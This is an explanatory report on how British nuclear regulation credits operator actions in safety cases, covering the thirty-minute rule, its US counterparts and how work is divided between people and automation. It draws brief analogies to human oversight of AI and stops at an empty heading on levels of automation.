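# Crediting Operator Actions in Nuclear Safety Cases, and What the Limits Imply for Human Oversight of AI

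## Safety cases and what it means to credit an operator action

A nuclear safety case is the documents in which the company running a nuclear site argues, with evidence, that the site is safe enough to operate. Much of the argument concerns equipment, but some of it concerns people. The company *credits* an operator action when its safety argument relies on a member of staff noticing a fault and acting in time to prevent an accident. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites, judges whether the evidence supports such a claim. Developers of AI systems face a similar question when they rely on a person to catch a system's failures.

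The *licensee* is the company that holds the site licence (ONR also uses the wider term *dutyholder*). Below, *operator* means a person at the controls.

### Crediting a pump start

Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump stops. An alarm sounds in the control room, an operator works out what has happened and starts a backup pump, and the fuel stays cool. This example is made up, but ONR's guidance for its inspectors, *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), says that the safety of nuclear installations often requires claims on human action.

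In the safety case, the licensee would set this out as a claim supported by arguments, which are in turn supported by evidence. The claim is that if the main pump stops, the operator will start the backup before the fuel overheats. The arguments might be that the alarm makes clear which pump has stopped and that the crew has time to spare. The evidence might include a calculation of how fast the fuel heats up and timings of real crews doing the job. The regulator, ONR, describes the same structure in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases.

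A safety case credits an operator action if removing that action would weaken the argument. Operators do many useful things that no safety case credits. For example, if another pump starts automatically, the argument may hold without the operator's response, which is then an extra benefit. When the licensee does credit an action, the operator fills a role that an automatic switch might have filled, and the plant's safety depends on that person. If the operator misreads the alarm, the fuel will overheat unless another barrier holds.

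A credited action therefore needs proof, as a pump does. In the 2026 draft, ONR lists human actions among the "safety measures" that deliver a safety function, alongside structures and components, and asks licensees to classify them by their importance to safety. ONR calls the proof *substantiation*, which means showing with evidence that the action is feasible and sufficiently reliable. An action can be feasible without being reliable. If starting the pump takes four minutes and must happen within twenty to protect the fuel, the action is feasible, but it may still be unreliable, for example because the alarm looks like several others that usually mean nothing. ONR calls safety claims that depend on human actions *human-based safety claims*.

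### What binds the licensee and what guides the inspector

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and ONR may attach legally binding conditions to the licence. There are 36 standard conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026).

Several licence conditions apply to the pump start. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and condition 15 requires it to review its safety cases periodically. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) sets out others that concern the operator more directly. The licensee must make arrangements for training (condition 10), let only suitably qualified and experienced people perform duties that may affect safety (condition 12), and ensure that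 they follow written instructions when doing so (condition 24). Under condition 27, no plant may run unless its safety mechanisms, devices and circuits are connected and in good working order.

The conditions do not specify what makes a safety case "adequate", so inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) and the more detailed Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs), each of which covers one subject, such as *Human Reliability Analysis* or *Early initiation of safety systems*. Neither is law, although the SAPs restate a legal requirement in places. In *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), ONR describes the SAPs as a framework for consistent regulatory judgement and warns that they are not sufficient on their own as design or operational standards. A licensee may argue its case another way. The 2026 draft tells inspectors to take such a case on its merits, but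 they must be satisfied that it achieves equivalent safety. British nuclear law therefore has no checklist for deciding whether an operator action can be credited, and inspectors have to use their judgement.

That view rests on the ALARP test. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is ONR's shorthand for the duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty applies however small the risk already is, and meeting it starts with established good practice in engineering, operation and safety management.

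This means the licensee has to explain why the pump should not start automatically. ONR normally regards automatic initiation as more reliable than human action, especially where protection is needed early.

### Three analyses, three treatments of the operator

A safety case for a high-hazard plant, such as a power reactor, contains three kinds of fault analysis, and the operator's pump start can be treated differently in each.

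*Design basis analysis* is deliberately pessimistic. The licensee lists the faults that the plant must withstand, excluding faults originating within the facility that it expects less often than about once in 100,000 years. For each fault, as ONR explains in the 2026 draft, the analyst then assumes the worst single failure in the claimed safety measures, the worst permitted combination of equipment out for maintenance, and the worst starting state that the operating rules allow. The analysis is also pessimistic about operator actions. Inspectors expect a design in which nobody needs to act for roughly the first thirty minutes, and after that the licensee may claim an action only under stated conditions.

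*Probabilistic safety analysis* (PSA) models many accident sequences and their frequencies, using best estimates. Failure to start the pump is included alongside equipment failures, with its own probability. Because the analysis is meant to be realistic, ONR does not ask the analyst to assume thirty minutes of inaction. A pump start at twelve minutes may therefore count in a plant's PSA even though the design basis analysis gives it no credit, so a claim that "the safety case credits the operator" needs to specify which analysis is meant. The PSA also shows where a plant relies heavily on a single feature, and in the draft ONR asks licensees to identify and justify any feature that contributes about a tenth or more of the total risk.

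*Severe accident analysis* starts from the possibility that the other two analyses were wrong or incomplete, or that a safety measure failed unexpectedly. ONR reserves it for the highest hazards, such as operating reactors and spent fuel stores. The thirty-minute expectation does not apply to actions that limit the damage in a severe accident. The analyst again uses best estimates, though people may by then be working in conditions unlike any they have experienced. Under the 2014 SAPs, procedures for such conditions should account for the operators' likely physical and psychological state and the possibility that the plant around them has degraded.

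### Actions before, at and after the fault

The operator who answers an alarm is only the most visible person in a safety case. In its guide on human reliability ONR sorts human actions by where they fall in relation to the fault:

- **Type A** actions come before it, in maintenance, testing or calibration, where an error can leave equipment unable to work when needed. A technician sets the backup pump's control valve wrongly, and nobody notices for months.
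- **Type B** actions can start a fault. A maintenance worker isolates the wrong electrical supply and stops the main pump.
- **Type C** actions respond to a fault. The operator hears the alarm and starts the backup.

An error in one category can defeat an action in another. If the technician in the first example has disabled the backup pump, even a perfect response in the control room achieves nothing. ONR calls such slips latent errors because they stay hidden until a fault occurs and the equipment is needed. A licensee who wants credit for the Type C action therefore has to examine the Type A actions it relies on. In the 2014 SAPs, ONR adds long-term recovery actions in severe accidents to the list, and asks the analyst to model explicitly any dependence between errors, whether one person makes them or several.

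### The conditions for claiming an action

The most direct statement of when an operator may count is paragraph 633 of the 2014 SAPs, which ONR reproduces in the same guide. It allows a licensee to claim an operator action as part of a safety measure only if all of the following hold:

- sufficient time is available;
- the operator has adequate information to diagnose the fault;
- for an existing facility, appropriate written procedures exist and the licensee can assure compliance with them;
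- the operator has had suitable training.

ONR also expects the safety case to analyse any claimed action appropriately. For the pump start, this means comparing the time before the fuel overheats with the time a crew needs, and checking that the crew can tell from the displays whether the pump has stopped or, say, the flow meter has broken.

Because the paragraph says "only if", a licensee that fails one condition has no claim, but meeting them all does not guarantee that the claim is accepted. The inspector may still ask whether the action is reliable enough and whether a machine should do it. The paragraph gives no numbers, so evidence must establish how much time is sufficient and how reliable a trained person with a good procedure is.

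Much of that evidence falls under the twelve human factors principles, labelled EHF. The table states them in plain words and gives each subject's number in the 2026 draft.

| 2014 number | What ONR expects of the licensee | Number in 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| EHF.1 | Deal with human factors systematically throughout the facility's life | EHF.1 |
| EHF.2 | Minimise dependence on people for reaching and keeping a safe state; justify the split of safety actions between people and equipment | EHF.2 (reworded) |
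| EHF.3 | Find the human actions that can affect safety, in normal running, faults and accidents | EHF.3 |
| EHF.4 | Find the administrative controls that keep the plant within its operating rules or return it to normal | EHF.4 (now on human-based safety claims) |
| EHF.5 | Analyse the tasks that matter to safety and show that people can do them | EHF.5 |
| EHF.6 | Design workspaces that support reliable work | EHF.6 |
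| EHF.7 | Provide displays and controls that serve in normal running, faults and accidents | EHF.7 |
| EHF.8 | Work out what competence each job needs, and deliver it | EHF.8 |
| EHF.9 | Write procedures that help people perform reliably | EHF.9 |
| EHF.10 | Analyse the reliability of all human actions and administrative controls necessary for safety | EHF.12 |
| EHF.11 | Have enough competent people in all operational states | EHF.10 |
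| EHF.12 | Make sure that people are fit for duty | EHF.11 |

The principles apply to designs as well as to working plants. For a new design, ONR wants most of the human factors analysis done before construction, while the layout can still be changed or an automatic start added. Generic Design Assessment, the UK regulators' staged review of a reactor design before anyone is licensed to build it, therefore has to consider future operators.

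### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

As of early October 2026, the 2014 SAPs, with minor corrections made in January 2020, remain the current edition, but ONR is close to replacing them. When it announced a review in September 2025, ONR planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025). *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (ONR, 2026) announced a consultation from 27 July to 18 September and gave December 2026 as the new date for the final text.

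The review coincides with a political push for faster nuclear building. In January 2025 the Prime Minister commissioned an independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, and in November it delivered 47 recommendations. According to ONR's account in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the taskforce's central finding was that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. The government accepted the recommendations in principle. In *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, which accompanied its plan of March 2026, the government said it expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that in mid-September ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed and what they still intended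 to change.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported in its interim findings that many stakeholders wanted ONR and licensees to re-evaluate how they apply ALARP, because disputes over "reasonably practicable" fed a culture of risk aversion. The government responded with guidance containing nine principles on applying ALARP and a related environmental test, according to *Unlocking the future* by the law firm Burges Salmon. The legal duty itself remains in force, and ONR restates it in the 2026 draft, still based on the 1974 Act.

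ONR's draft proposes replacing "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. It also raises some of the numbers. For design basis faults, the level for a person off the site would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts, a unit of radiation dose (ONR, 2026). Inspectors would not treat a fault as significant if the possible doses fall below these levels, so raising them could shorten the list of faults that a licensee must study, and therefore the list of operator actions it must substantiate. ONR intends to revise its risk framework again after a government expert panel reports on the tolerability of nuclear risk.

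The changes for operator actions are smaller, and ONR's consultation paper has no separate heading for human factors. The draft keeps the substance of paragraph 633, with time, information, procedures and training still the conditions for crediting an operator action. It drops two phrases, one limiting the procedures condition to existing facilities and the other requiring the licensee to assure compliance with the procedures. Compliance reappears in weaker form under EHF.9, which says procedures should "ensure compliance with the safety case". EHF.2 is also looser. The 2014 version calls for minimising dependence on human action without qualification, while the draft wants a hierarchy of controls to inform the decision to rely on people and refers to minimising human intervention "in short timescales". It is hard to tell whether inspectors would accept more claims under that wording, since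 ONR may have changed it only for brevity.

The clearest change among the TAGs is to the guidance on safety cases in general. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR announced a single new guide, TAG-001, to replace two older ones. It aims to make safety cases practical documents that licensees use again. The human reliability guide dates from December 2022 and is due for its next major review in December 2027, and the guide on early initiation dates from November 2024. Both guides cite the 2014 principles by number, so ONR will have to correct at least those references when the new edition of the principles appears.

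## The thirty-minute rule

The thirty-minute rule is the expectation that nobody needs to act for the first thirty minutes or so of a design basis fault. It comes from two principles on safety systems in the 2014 SAPs, ESS.8 and ESS.9, and a short paragraph under each. Safety systems detect dangerous conditions and respond to them, as a reactor's shutdown and emergency cooling systems do. ONR explains how to apply the rule in TAG 010, its guide on early initiation of these systems.

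### The two principles

ESS.8 covers faults that develop quickly, typically in less than thirty minutes. For these, ONR wants safety systems to start automatically and work without human help. ESS.9 covers faults in which people eventually have to step in. Here the licensee should demonstrate that the safety system can run unaided for long enough before they do.

Paragraph 404, under ESS.8, states that operators should be able to start safety systems and deal with anything that might threaten safety, but the design should make sure they cannot cancel a correct safety action. Paragraph 405, under ESS.9, cites international good practice for power reactors, which is that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes".

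In practice, this affects how large equipment has to be. If emergency cooling draws on a tank of water, the tank has to hold enough that nobody needs to top it up early in the fault. If the tank lasts only twenty minutes, the designer cannot meet the expectation by promising that the crew will refill it quickly. The design needs a bigger tank or a second supply that starts automatically.

### Where the number comes from

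ONR describes the thirty minutes as a design principle, meant to make designers provide automatic systems large enough that safety does not depend on quick human action. In an appendix to TAG 010, ONR says the figure does not rest on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It adds that such an analysis would give a different answer for each event, and that the answer would also depend on the plant's design, how the licensee runs it and what support the operators have.

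The principle rests on ONR's view that operators are most likely to make a mistake immediately after a fault begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms before they understand what has happened. ONR holds that the risk then falls as they gain time to reach a considered decision. This is plausible, but ONR cites no measurements for it in the guide.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Item B-17* records a 1982 estimate of the value of a time criterion for operator actions. NRC staff assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail about once in 10,000. They used these assumptions in a cost-benefit calculation, and the NRC acknowledged very large uncertainties in the result.

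It is harder to find out who first chose thirty minutes. TAG 010 quotes two international bodies, but neither passage contains a derivation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers thirty minutes only as an example of a minimum, and says the assumed time should be justified and validated for the specific reactor. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) states the figure outright. The British principles go back to 1979, but TAG 010 does not record which edition introduced the number. American engineers were writing criteria for operator actions by about 1977, so the general idea of protecting operators from early demands is roughly half a century old.

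### The timeline in minutes

ONR's appendix divides a fault into seven moments. The last column of this table gives made-up times for a simple case.

| Moment | Meaning | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs a safety system to operate | 0 |
| T1 | An alarm or display tells the operator so | 2 |
| Tp | By estimate, the operators have noticed the event, diagnosed it and are ready to act | 14 |
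| T2 | The analysis may start to credit manual action | 32 |
| Tc | By estimate, the operators have finished the action | 44 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the system they are starting must be running | 50 |
| T4 | The plant is in a safe, settled state | later |

Suppose the main cooling pump stops and an automatic system takes over, drawing water from a tank. The tank holds enough water to give an operator until minute 50 to bring in a second supply. The alarm sounds at minute 2. The crew needs twelve minutes to work out what happened and plan a response, and another twelve to bring in the second supply.

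The crew is ready at minute 14, but the analysis may not credit it yet. T2 is either thirty minutes after the alarm or Tp, whichever is later:

T2 = max(T1 + 30, Tp) = max(32, 14) = 32

Adding the twelve minutes of work gives Tc = 44. The deadline, T3, is 50, so the claim passes with six minutes in hand.

The analyst assumes that the crew sits idle between minute 14 and minute 32, though nobody expects a real crew to do so. ONR treats those eighteen minutes as a margin, and asks inspectors to consider whether it is large enough to cover the uncertainty in the licensee's estimate of how people will behave. The estimate of Tp should itself be cautious, and include time for operators to finish what they were doing, understand the situation and deal with a possible flood of alarms.

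The eighteen minutes protect only against slow diagnosis. The crew could take until minute 32 to understand the fault without changing the result, but the claim would fail if bringing in the second supply took seven minutes longer than planned. ONR recommends testing the timings for this kind of cliff edge, where a foreseeable delay turns success into failure.

Either of two changes to the example would make the claim fail. If the valve for the second supply were on the far side of the site, fifteen minutes away, the analyst would add that travel time and twelve minutes of work to minute 32. Tc would then be 59, nine minutes too late. If the valve stayed where it was but the fault was confusing, the crew might not be ready until minute 41. T2 would then be 41 and Tc would be 53, three minutes too late.

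| Case | Crew ready (Tp) | Finish under the rule (Tc) | Finish if the crew acts when ready | Deadline (T3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 44 | 26 | 50 |
| Fifteen minutes' travel | 14 | 59 | 41 | 50 |
| Confusing fault | 41 | 53 | 53 | 50 |

The fourth column shows why the claims fail. In the long-walk case, a crew that set off as soon as it was ready would finish at minute 41, comfortably in time. This claim fails only because the rule assumes a wait, and it would hold if the tank lasted an hour. In the confusing-fault case, the claim fails with or without the rule.

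The same column shows roughly how a probabilistic safety analysis would time the original case. Without the compulsory wait, the crew finishes at minute 26 with 24 minutes to spare. (A true best estimate might be earlier still, since the design basis figure for Tp is deliberately cautious.)

### When the clock starts, and why it does not restart

Paragraph 405 counts the thirty minutes from the start of safety system initiation. In TAG 010, ONR interprets this as the moment when the plant indicates the demand to the operator, because operators cannot diagnose a fault they do not know about. WENRA counts from the initiating event. For many faults the two moments are nearly the same, but they differ when the alarm is late.

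Suppose the alarm in the original case sounds at minute 10. ONR counts the thirty minutes from the alarm, so the analyst cannot credit the crew before minute 40. The work then ends at minute 52 and the claim fails. WENRA counts from the event, so the crew may start at minute 30 and finish at minute 42. ONR's version is stricter whenever the alarm comes late, and it gives the designer a reason to provide an earlier one.

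WENRA's text covers only reactors, whereas the SAPs apply the expectation more widely. If a design does need someone to act within the thirty minutes, WENRA says the licensee has to justify the action and support it with clear written procedures that crews regularly practise in a full-scope simulator.

The thirty-minute rule applies only at the start of a scenario. ONR intends it to give people time to take in an unexpected event, so it does not restart when new information arrives. The licensee must still show that there is enough time for every later task. This seems reasonable when the later tasks follow from the first diagnosis. But an unrelated second failure could surprise a crew as much as the first did, and because the rule no longer applies, protection has to come from the licensee's evidence that the crew has enough time.

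### What operators may do in the meantime

The rule restricts what the safety case may depend on, but it does not forbid operators to act. An operator who sees a problem developing may start a safety system before it starts automatically. If a system fails to start or does not work properly, ONR says the design should not prevent operators from trying to restore it or from bringing the plant to a safe state some other way. A licensee may also want early action for commercial reasons, but it must show that the action cannot undo a correctly working safety system.

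Operators should not be able to switch off or turn down a working safety system while the protection signal for it is still active. A crew that misreads the plant in the first few minutes could otherwise remove the protection keeping the fuel cool, as the crew at Three Mile Island did in 1979 when it cut back the emergency cooling.

These permissions can conflict, since a lock that stops a mistaken operator could also stop one who is right. ONR's answer depends on whether the safety system is working correctly, so the operator must be able to tell. Another principle, ESS.13, therefore calls for direct confirmation that a demand has arisen and that the safety system has operated fully and correctly, and of whether the plant has gone beyond the limits within which the system can cope. ONR prefers this information to come from the system that carries out the safety action. A related paragraph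 makes the same point about automatic detection. If the aim is to start a flow of coolant, the instruments should measure the flow, not infer it from the pump's electrical power.

### Work outside the control room

The IAEA's guidance suggests sixty minutes as a possible minimum for field actions, those taken outside the control room, compared with thirty for actions inside it. Control room operators can often act by pressing a button, while field operators may have to collect equipment, cross the plant and turn a valve by hand.

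ONR has not adopted the sixty-minute figure. When the control room directs the work, ONR wants the design basis analysis to allow at least thirty minutes for detection and diagnosis, then add time for communication, travel and the task itself. The long walk in the example reached 59 minutes this way. ONR accepts that sixty minutes may be a useful assumption early in a design, but warns that it may prove too short even on a best estimate. When a field operator makes the diagnosis alone, the thirty minutes should generally apply to them too.

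### Exceptions

For a new plant at the design stage, ONR strongly expects the licensee to meet the rule so far as is reasonably practicable. At existing plants, the tanks and pumps are already in place, and some safety cases rely on operators acting sooner. Inspectors judge these cases individually. The licensee needs a robust ALARP argument that automating the system is not reasonably practicable, and an analysis showing that operators can act in time with some margin.

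ONR also sets out what an early action should look like. The alarm should be obvious and unambiguous. The action should be simple and well understood, with clear written instructions, and operators should get feedback on whether it has worked. Training should be regular and focus on the decision to act, because operators will rarely have made that decision before and may know that it could be expensive.

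Some facilities are simple enough that the rule has little value. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already controlling the load. Only a few things can go wrong, the driver can see them clearly, and the right response is always to stop the crane. A licensee might credit the driver with doing this in much less than thirty minutes. At a chemical plant, workers may protect themselves by making the process safe and leaving, or simply by leaving, and here too the licensee may claim a shorter time if analysis supports it.

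These exceptions fit the purpose of the rule, because the thirty minutes are mainly for working out what is happening and the crane driver has almost nothing to work out. The licensee must still justify not applying the rule, and inspectors check the evidence for the action.

### The American approach

American engineers also began with time limits. By about 1977 the American Nuclear Society (ANS) had produced *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, which covered the actions a plant's design requires but not those that are merely useful.

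*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes two time tests in a later draft of this standard, known as N660. The first set a minimum interval before the design could rely on an operator, and made it longer for rarer and more severe events. The second allowed time for carrying out the action, including at least 45 seconds to make each separate manipulation and check that it had worked, so eight manipulations would need at least six minutes. If a design failed either test, the action had to be automatic.

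In simulator exercises, Beare and colleagues found that response times were generally within the draft's limits but did not rise systematically with severity. This weakens the case for grading the wait by severity instead of giving every fault thirty minutes. They also doubted the draft's account, in which operators recover from shock, diagnose the fault and only then act. Operators often respond to symptoms before they have a full diagnosis, then refine the diagnosis based on how the plant reacts. ONR's timeline makes a similar simplification by putting planning before action.

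Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, in *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1984), went further and called the N660 approach inadequate because it treated reliability as depending only on time. They wrote that too little time may guarantee failure, but "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation".

Despite the criticism, ANS published the standard in 1984 and revised it in 1994. The conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* reports that a working group examined newer industry data before that revision to see whether the time tests held up, and that NRC hoped to use the new edition to settle its own long-running question about a time criterion. According to the scope of the 1994 edition, reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the intervals are minimum values that a design must provide before it can credit an action, not predictions of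 how fast operators work. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track time-limited actions. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

NRC itself never imposed the general time criterion it had been considering since 1978. It closed the question in 2000 without new requirements. Its staff concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies had dealt with the concern.

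NRC's method for judging credited actions began with digital protection systems. These may use the same software in several channels, so one software fault could disable all of them. Licensees therefore carry out a diversity analysis to show what else would protect the plant, which is sometimes an operator's action. In 2014 NRC announced guidance on when such an analysis may credit manual action. It had revised the draft after commenters asked for more help with uncertainty in the times involved. NRC (2016) replaced that guidance with guidance on credited manual actions in general.

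Under the 2016 guidance, the licensee calculates the time available from the plant's behaviour and estimates the time required from the individual steps, including diagnosis, communication and travel. The time available must exceed the time required by an adequate margin. The NRC has no standard margin, but one method it accepts is to allow enough time for operators to recover from any single credible mistake. The licensee then checks the estimates with real crews in a simulator, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. If no manual strategy succeeds, the licensee should consider automation.

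The guidance does mention thirty minutes, but as an example of a small margin. If the margin is small, "such as less than 30 minutes", NRC staff look more closely and expect at least two methods of checking the estimate before the full simulator trial. In the original worked example, the operators have 48 minutes between the alarm and the deadline and need 24, so the margin is 24 minutes and the claim could succeed after closer review. With the fifteen-minute walk they need 39 minutes, which leaves nine. An American licensee could still try to show that nine minutes is enough, whereas the thirty-minute rule would stop a British designer from making the claim in a design basis analysis. With the confusing fault, the operators need 51 minutes but have only 48, so the claim fails under either approach.

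NRC takes the same approach to fires, after which plant staff may have to work equipment by hand around the plant. Its fire report, NUREG-1852, helps NRC staff judge whether these actions are feasible and reliable, and draws on the 1994 ANS standard. The 2016 guidance refers to the fire report for an example of how to allow for uncertainty when setting a time margin.

### Is a fixed number arbitrary?

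The obvious objection to the British rule is that it treats easy and baffling faults alike. In the original example, it gives no credit for eighteen minutes in which a trained crew would probably be doing useful work. Making up for that lost time may require a larger tank, and the money might have bought more safety elsewhere. ONR also cannot use data to defend thirty minutes over twenty or forty, since it says the figure did not come from an analysis of operators' needs.

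The best reply is that designers size a tank long before there is a finished control room, a set of procedures or a trained crew to time. Any estimate of operator speed at that stage is partly guesswork by people who would find a short time convenient. NRC guidance warns that expert estimates of these times are open to bias and that their uncertainty is hard to quantify. A fixed minimum gives designers a figure to work with while the evidence is poor.

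The rule can also delay credit for an action but never bring it forward, because if diagnosis takes longer than thirty minutes, the longer time governs. If thirty minutes is too long for a particular fault, the licensee pays for equipment it didn't need, and if it is too short, an honest estimate of Tp should reveal the problem. It is therefore fair to call the exact figure arbitrary, but that is a much weaker criticism of having a minimum at all.

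This defence is weaker for an existing plant, because the licensee can time real crews and a bigger tank may be very expensive. ONR allows for this by being willing to judge existing plants case by case, which brings its approach for them close to the American comparison of time required with time available.

A more serious risk is that people treat thirty minutes as proof that an action will succeed. ONR warns its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on operators and may not be the main one. If a gauge is misleading, a crew may spend the whole half-hour becoming more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

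## Dividing work between people and automation

A designer has to decide whether a person should do a job before anyone can time the operator's action. Human factors specialists call this decision *allocation of function*. It falls under EHF.2, the principle on minimising and justifying reliance on people, which TAG 064 helps inspectors apply. ONR says TAG 064 provides broad expectations and is not a detailed technical manual, so most of the detailed methods below come from American research and international standards.

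### The hierarchy of safety measures

ONR ranks the ways of delivering a safety function in its principle EKP.5. Passive measures, such as a tank that drains onto the fuel by gravity, come first because they need no power, signals or people. Systems that start automatically come next, followed by equipment that someone has to start by hand. Administrative controls, such as a written limit on how much material may be in a room, rank below these.

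In its guide on procedures and administrative controls, ONR expects the safety case to explain why options higher up the hierarchy are not reasonably practicable. For the backup pump, the designer therefore has to show that neither a gravity-fed tank nor an automatic start is reasonably practicable. The designer can cite cost, but under the ALARP test the cost has to be grossly disproportionate to the risk that the better option would remove.

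O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a research review for the NRC, list several reasons for keeping people involved. Some decisions have such serious consequences that a person should make them. Some tasks are too difficult or expensive to automate, or the plant lacks the sensors that automation would need. People can also deal with events that the designers did not foresee, and take over when automation fails. A missing sensor is a weak reason if the plant could install one. The need to handle unforeseen events is a much stronger reason, but it is hard to credit operators' responses to such events in a safety case, because nobody can write a procedure or time a crew for them in advance.

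Moving up the hierarchy does not remove people entirely. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us...* that a valve left closed after maintenance can defeat passive cooling. The designer has then replaced a Type C action in the control room with a Type A action by a maintenance crew. This is usually an improvement, because the crew can check its work without a fault in progress, but the safety case still has to cover the maintenance action.

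### One function, step by step

American practice still builds on two reports that the NRC sponsored in the early 1980s. NUREG/CR-2623 reviewed the literature, and NUREG/CR-3331 used it to develop a procedure for nuclear plants. The designer defines the functions, determines whether automating each one is mandatory and whether it is feasible, and then assigns it. Later standards add a check on the operator's whole job after the functions are assigned.

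Suppose the crew in the earlier example has brought in its second water supply, and the plant now needs cooling water for three days. "Control the cooling water" is too broad a task to assign. The designer might divide it into keeping the tank level steady, choosing which source to draw from, starting a spare pump if the running one fails, and noticing leaks.

Automation is mandatory if the law requires it or if people cannot act fast enough. The thirty-minute rule effectively requires it for the first half-hour, but hours later a person usually has time to act. A simple valve can hold the tank level. Choosing a water source is harder to automate, because the choice may depend on whether a pond is contaminated or a road is blocked, and the plant may have no instruments to detect either.

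The designer assigns each task by comparing how well people and machines would do it. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the early NRC work plotted human performance against machine performance and divided the plot into six regions. If only one can do the task well, the designer assigns it to that one. If both can, the designer prefers the better one, or can decide on other grounds, such as cost, if they would do about equally well. If neither can do it acceptably, the designer has to change the task.

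Here, the machine should hold the level, since people are bad at repeating the same small adjustment for three days. A person should choose the water source. Either could start the spare pump. Either could also miss a leak, because the automatic valve keeps topping up the tank and the level looks normal while water escapes. The designer therefore adds a meter to show how much water the valve lets in.

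Next, the designer reviews all the operator's tasks together. Under a 2000 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the designer considers whether the tasks preserve the operator's grasp of the situation and any manual skills needed for backup, and whether they add up to "challenging, interesting and satisfying jobs". In this example they may not. The combination is poor, even though each task looked reasonable separately, because the operator watches a steady level for many hours and then might have to choose a new source within minutes while also dealing with a failed pump.

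The designer tries again. Automating the spare pump would free the operator to choose a source, and a larger reserve would allow more time for the choice. The new meter also makes an automatic leak alarm feasible, which changes the answer to an earlier question. Every change alters the operator's job, so the designer has to check that job again.

A single fault can involve several kinds of allocation. Dickerson and colleagues describe a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor's water to boil a separate supply of water. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, and the operator acts as backup. The operator then follows procedures to isolate the damaged generator, while natural circulation keeps water moving over the fuel without anyone controlling it.

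### Fitts's list and its critics

Comparing people with machines task by task goes back to a list that the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951. They rated people as better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, calculating and doing many things at once. Designers could use the list to assign each task to whichever was better at it.

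Parts of the list are out of date, since machines now recognise many patterns well, but updating it would not fix the main problem. As O'Hara and Higgins explain, critics object that the list treats automation as a substitute for a person, when in practice automation changes what the person does. Someone who used to adjust a valve now supervises a controller, and can fail in different ways. The list also encourages assigning each task to either a person or a machine, though the two may do it best together.

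The list is still used anyway. In 1999 the US Department of Defense turned it into a scoring sheet, with a weight for each ability and an option to assign the task to both human and machine. Under IEC 61839, the international standard for assigning functions in nuclear plants, designers are still expected to match tasks to human and machine capabilities. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) complained that engineers had made little progress on the problem in more than 60 years. The list may have lasted partly because it is quick and easy to use at a stage when designers have little else to go on.

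### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument against automating as much as possible is "Ironies of Automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published in 1983. Bainbridge argued that designers who see operators as unreliable and want to remove them also make errors, which then cause trouble for operators. Automating everything possible also leaves people with whatever tasks were too hard to automate, and these may not make a sensible job.

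Two duties usually remain, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

The skills needed to take over from automation fade without use, so even an operator who controlled the plant by hand for years may be out of practice after a long period of monitoring. Operators also learn how the plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants benefited from operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later operators would not have this experience. An operator called in by an alarm also has to work out what the plant is doing, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. The fault is also likely to be unusual, since the automation handles the ordinary ones.

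Monitoring automation is no easier. Even a motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as when a valve keeps refilling a leaking tank. If designers chose a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator may have no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

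Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in operator training. Simulators provide some of the practice that operators don't get on the job, but trainers can only simulate faults they have thought of.

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which O'Hara and Higgins discuss, fits her argument closely. The autopilot disconnected in cruise because of faulty airspeed readings, and the surprised pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed information, and all 228 people aboard died.

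Bainbridge's argument is in some tension with ONR's hierarchy, because a designer who minimises human action one task at a time could leave the operator with the job she described, made up of leftover tasks. The second half of EHF.2 provides some protection, because the designer must justify the allocation as well as reduce the number of human actions. The 2026 draft's phrase about minimising intervention "in short timescales" may also help, since it focuses on the moments when a person stepping in unprepared is least likely to cope.

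Her argument has less force against automatic protection that doesn't rely on a human backup. If a second independent system backs up an automatic pump start, for example, the safety case need not depend on an operator whose skills have faded. The argument matters most when the safety case relies on a person to take over if the automation fails.

### Levels of automation

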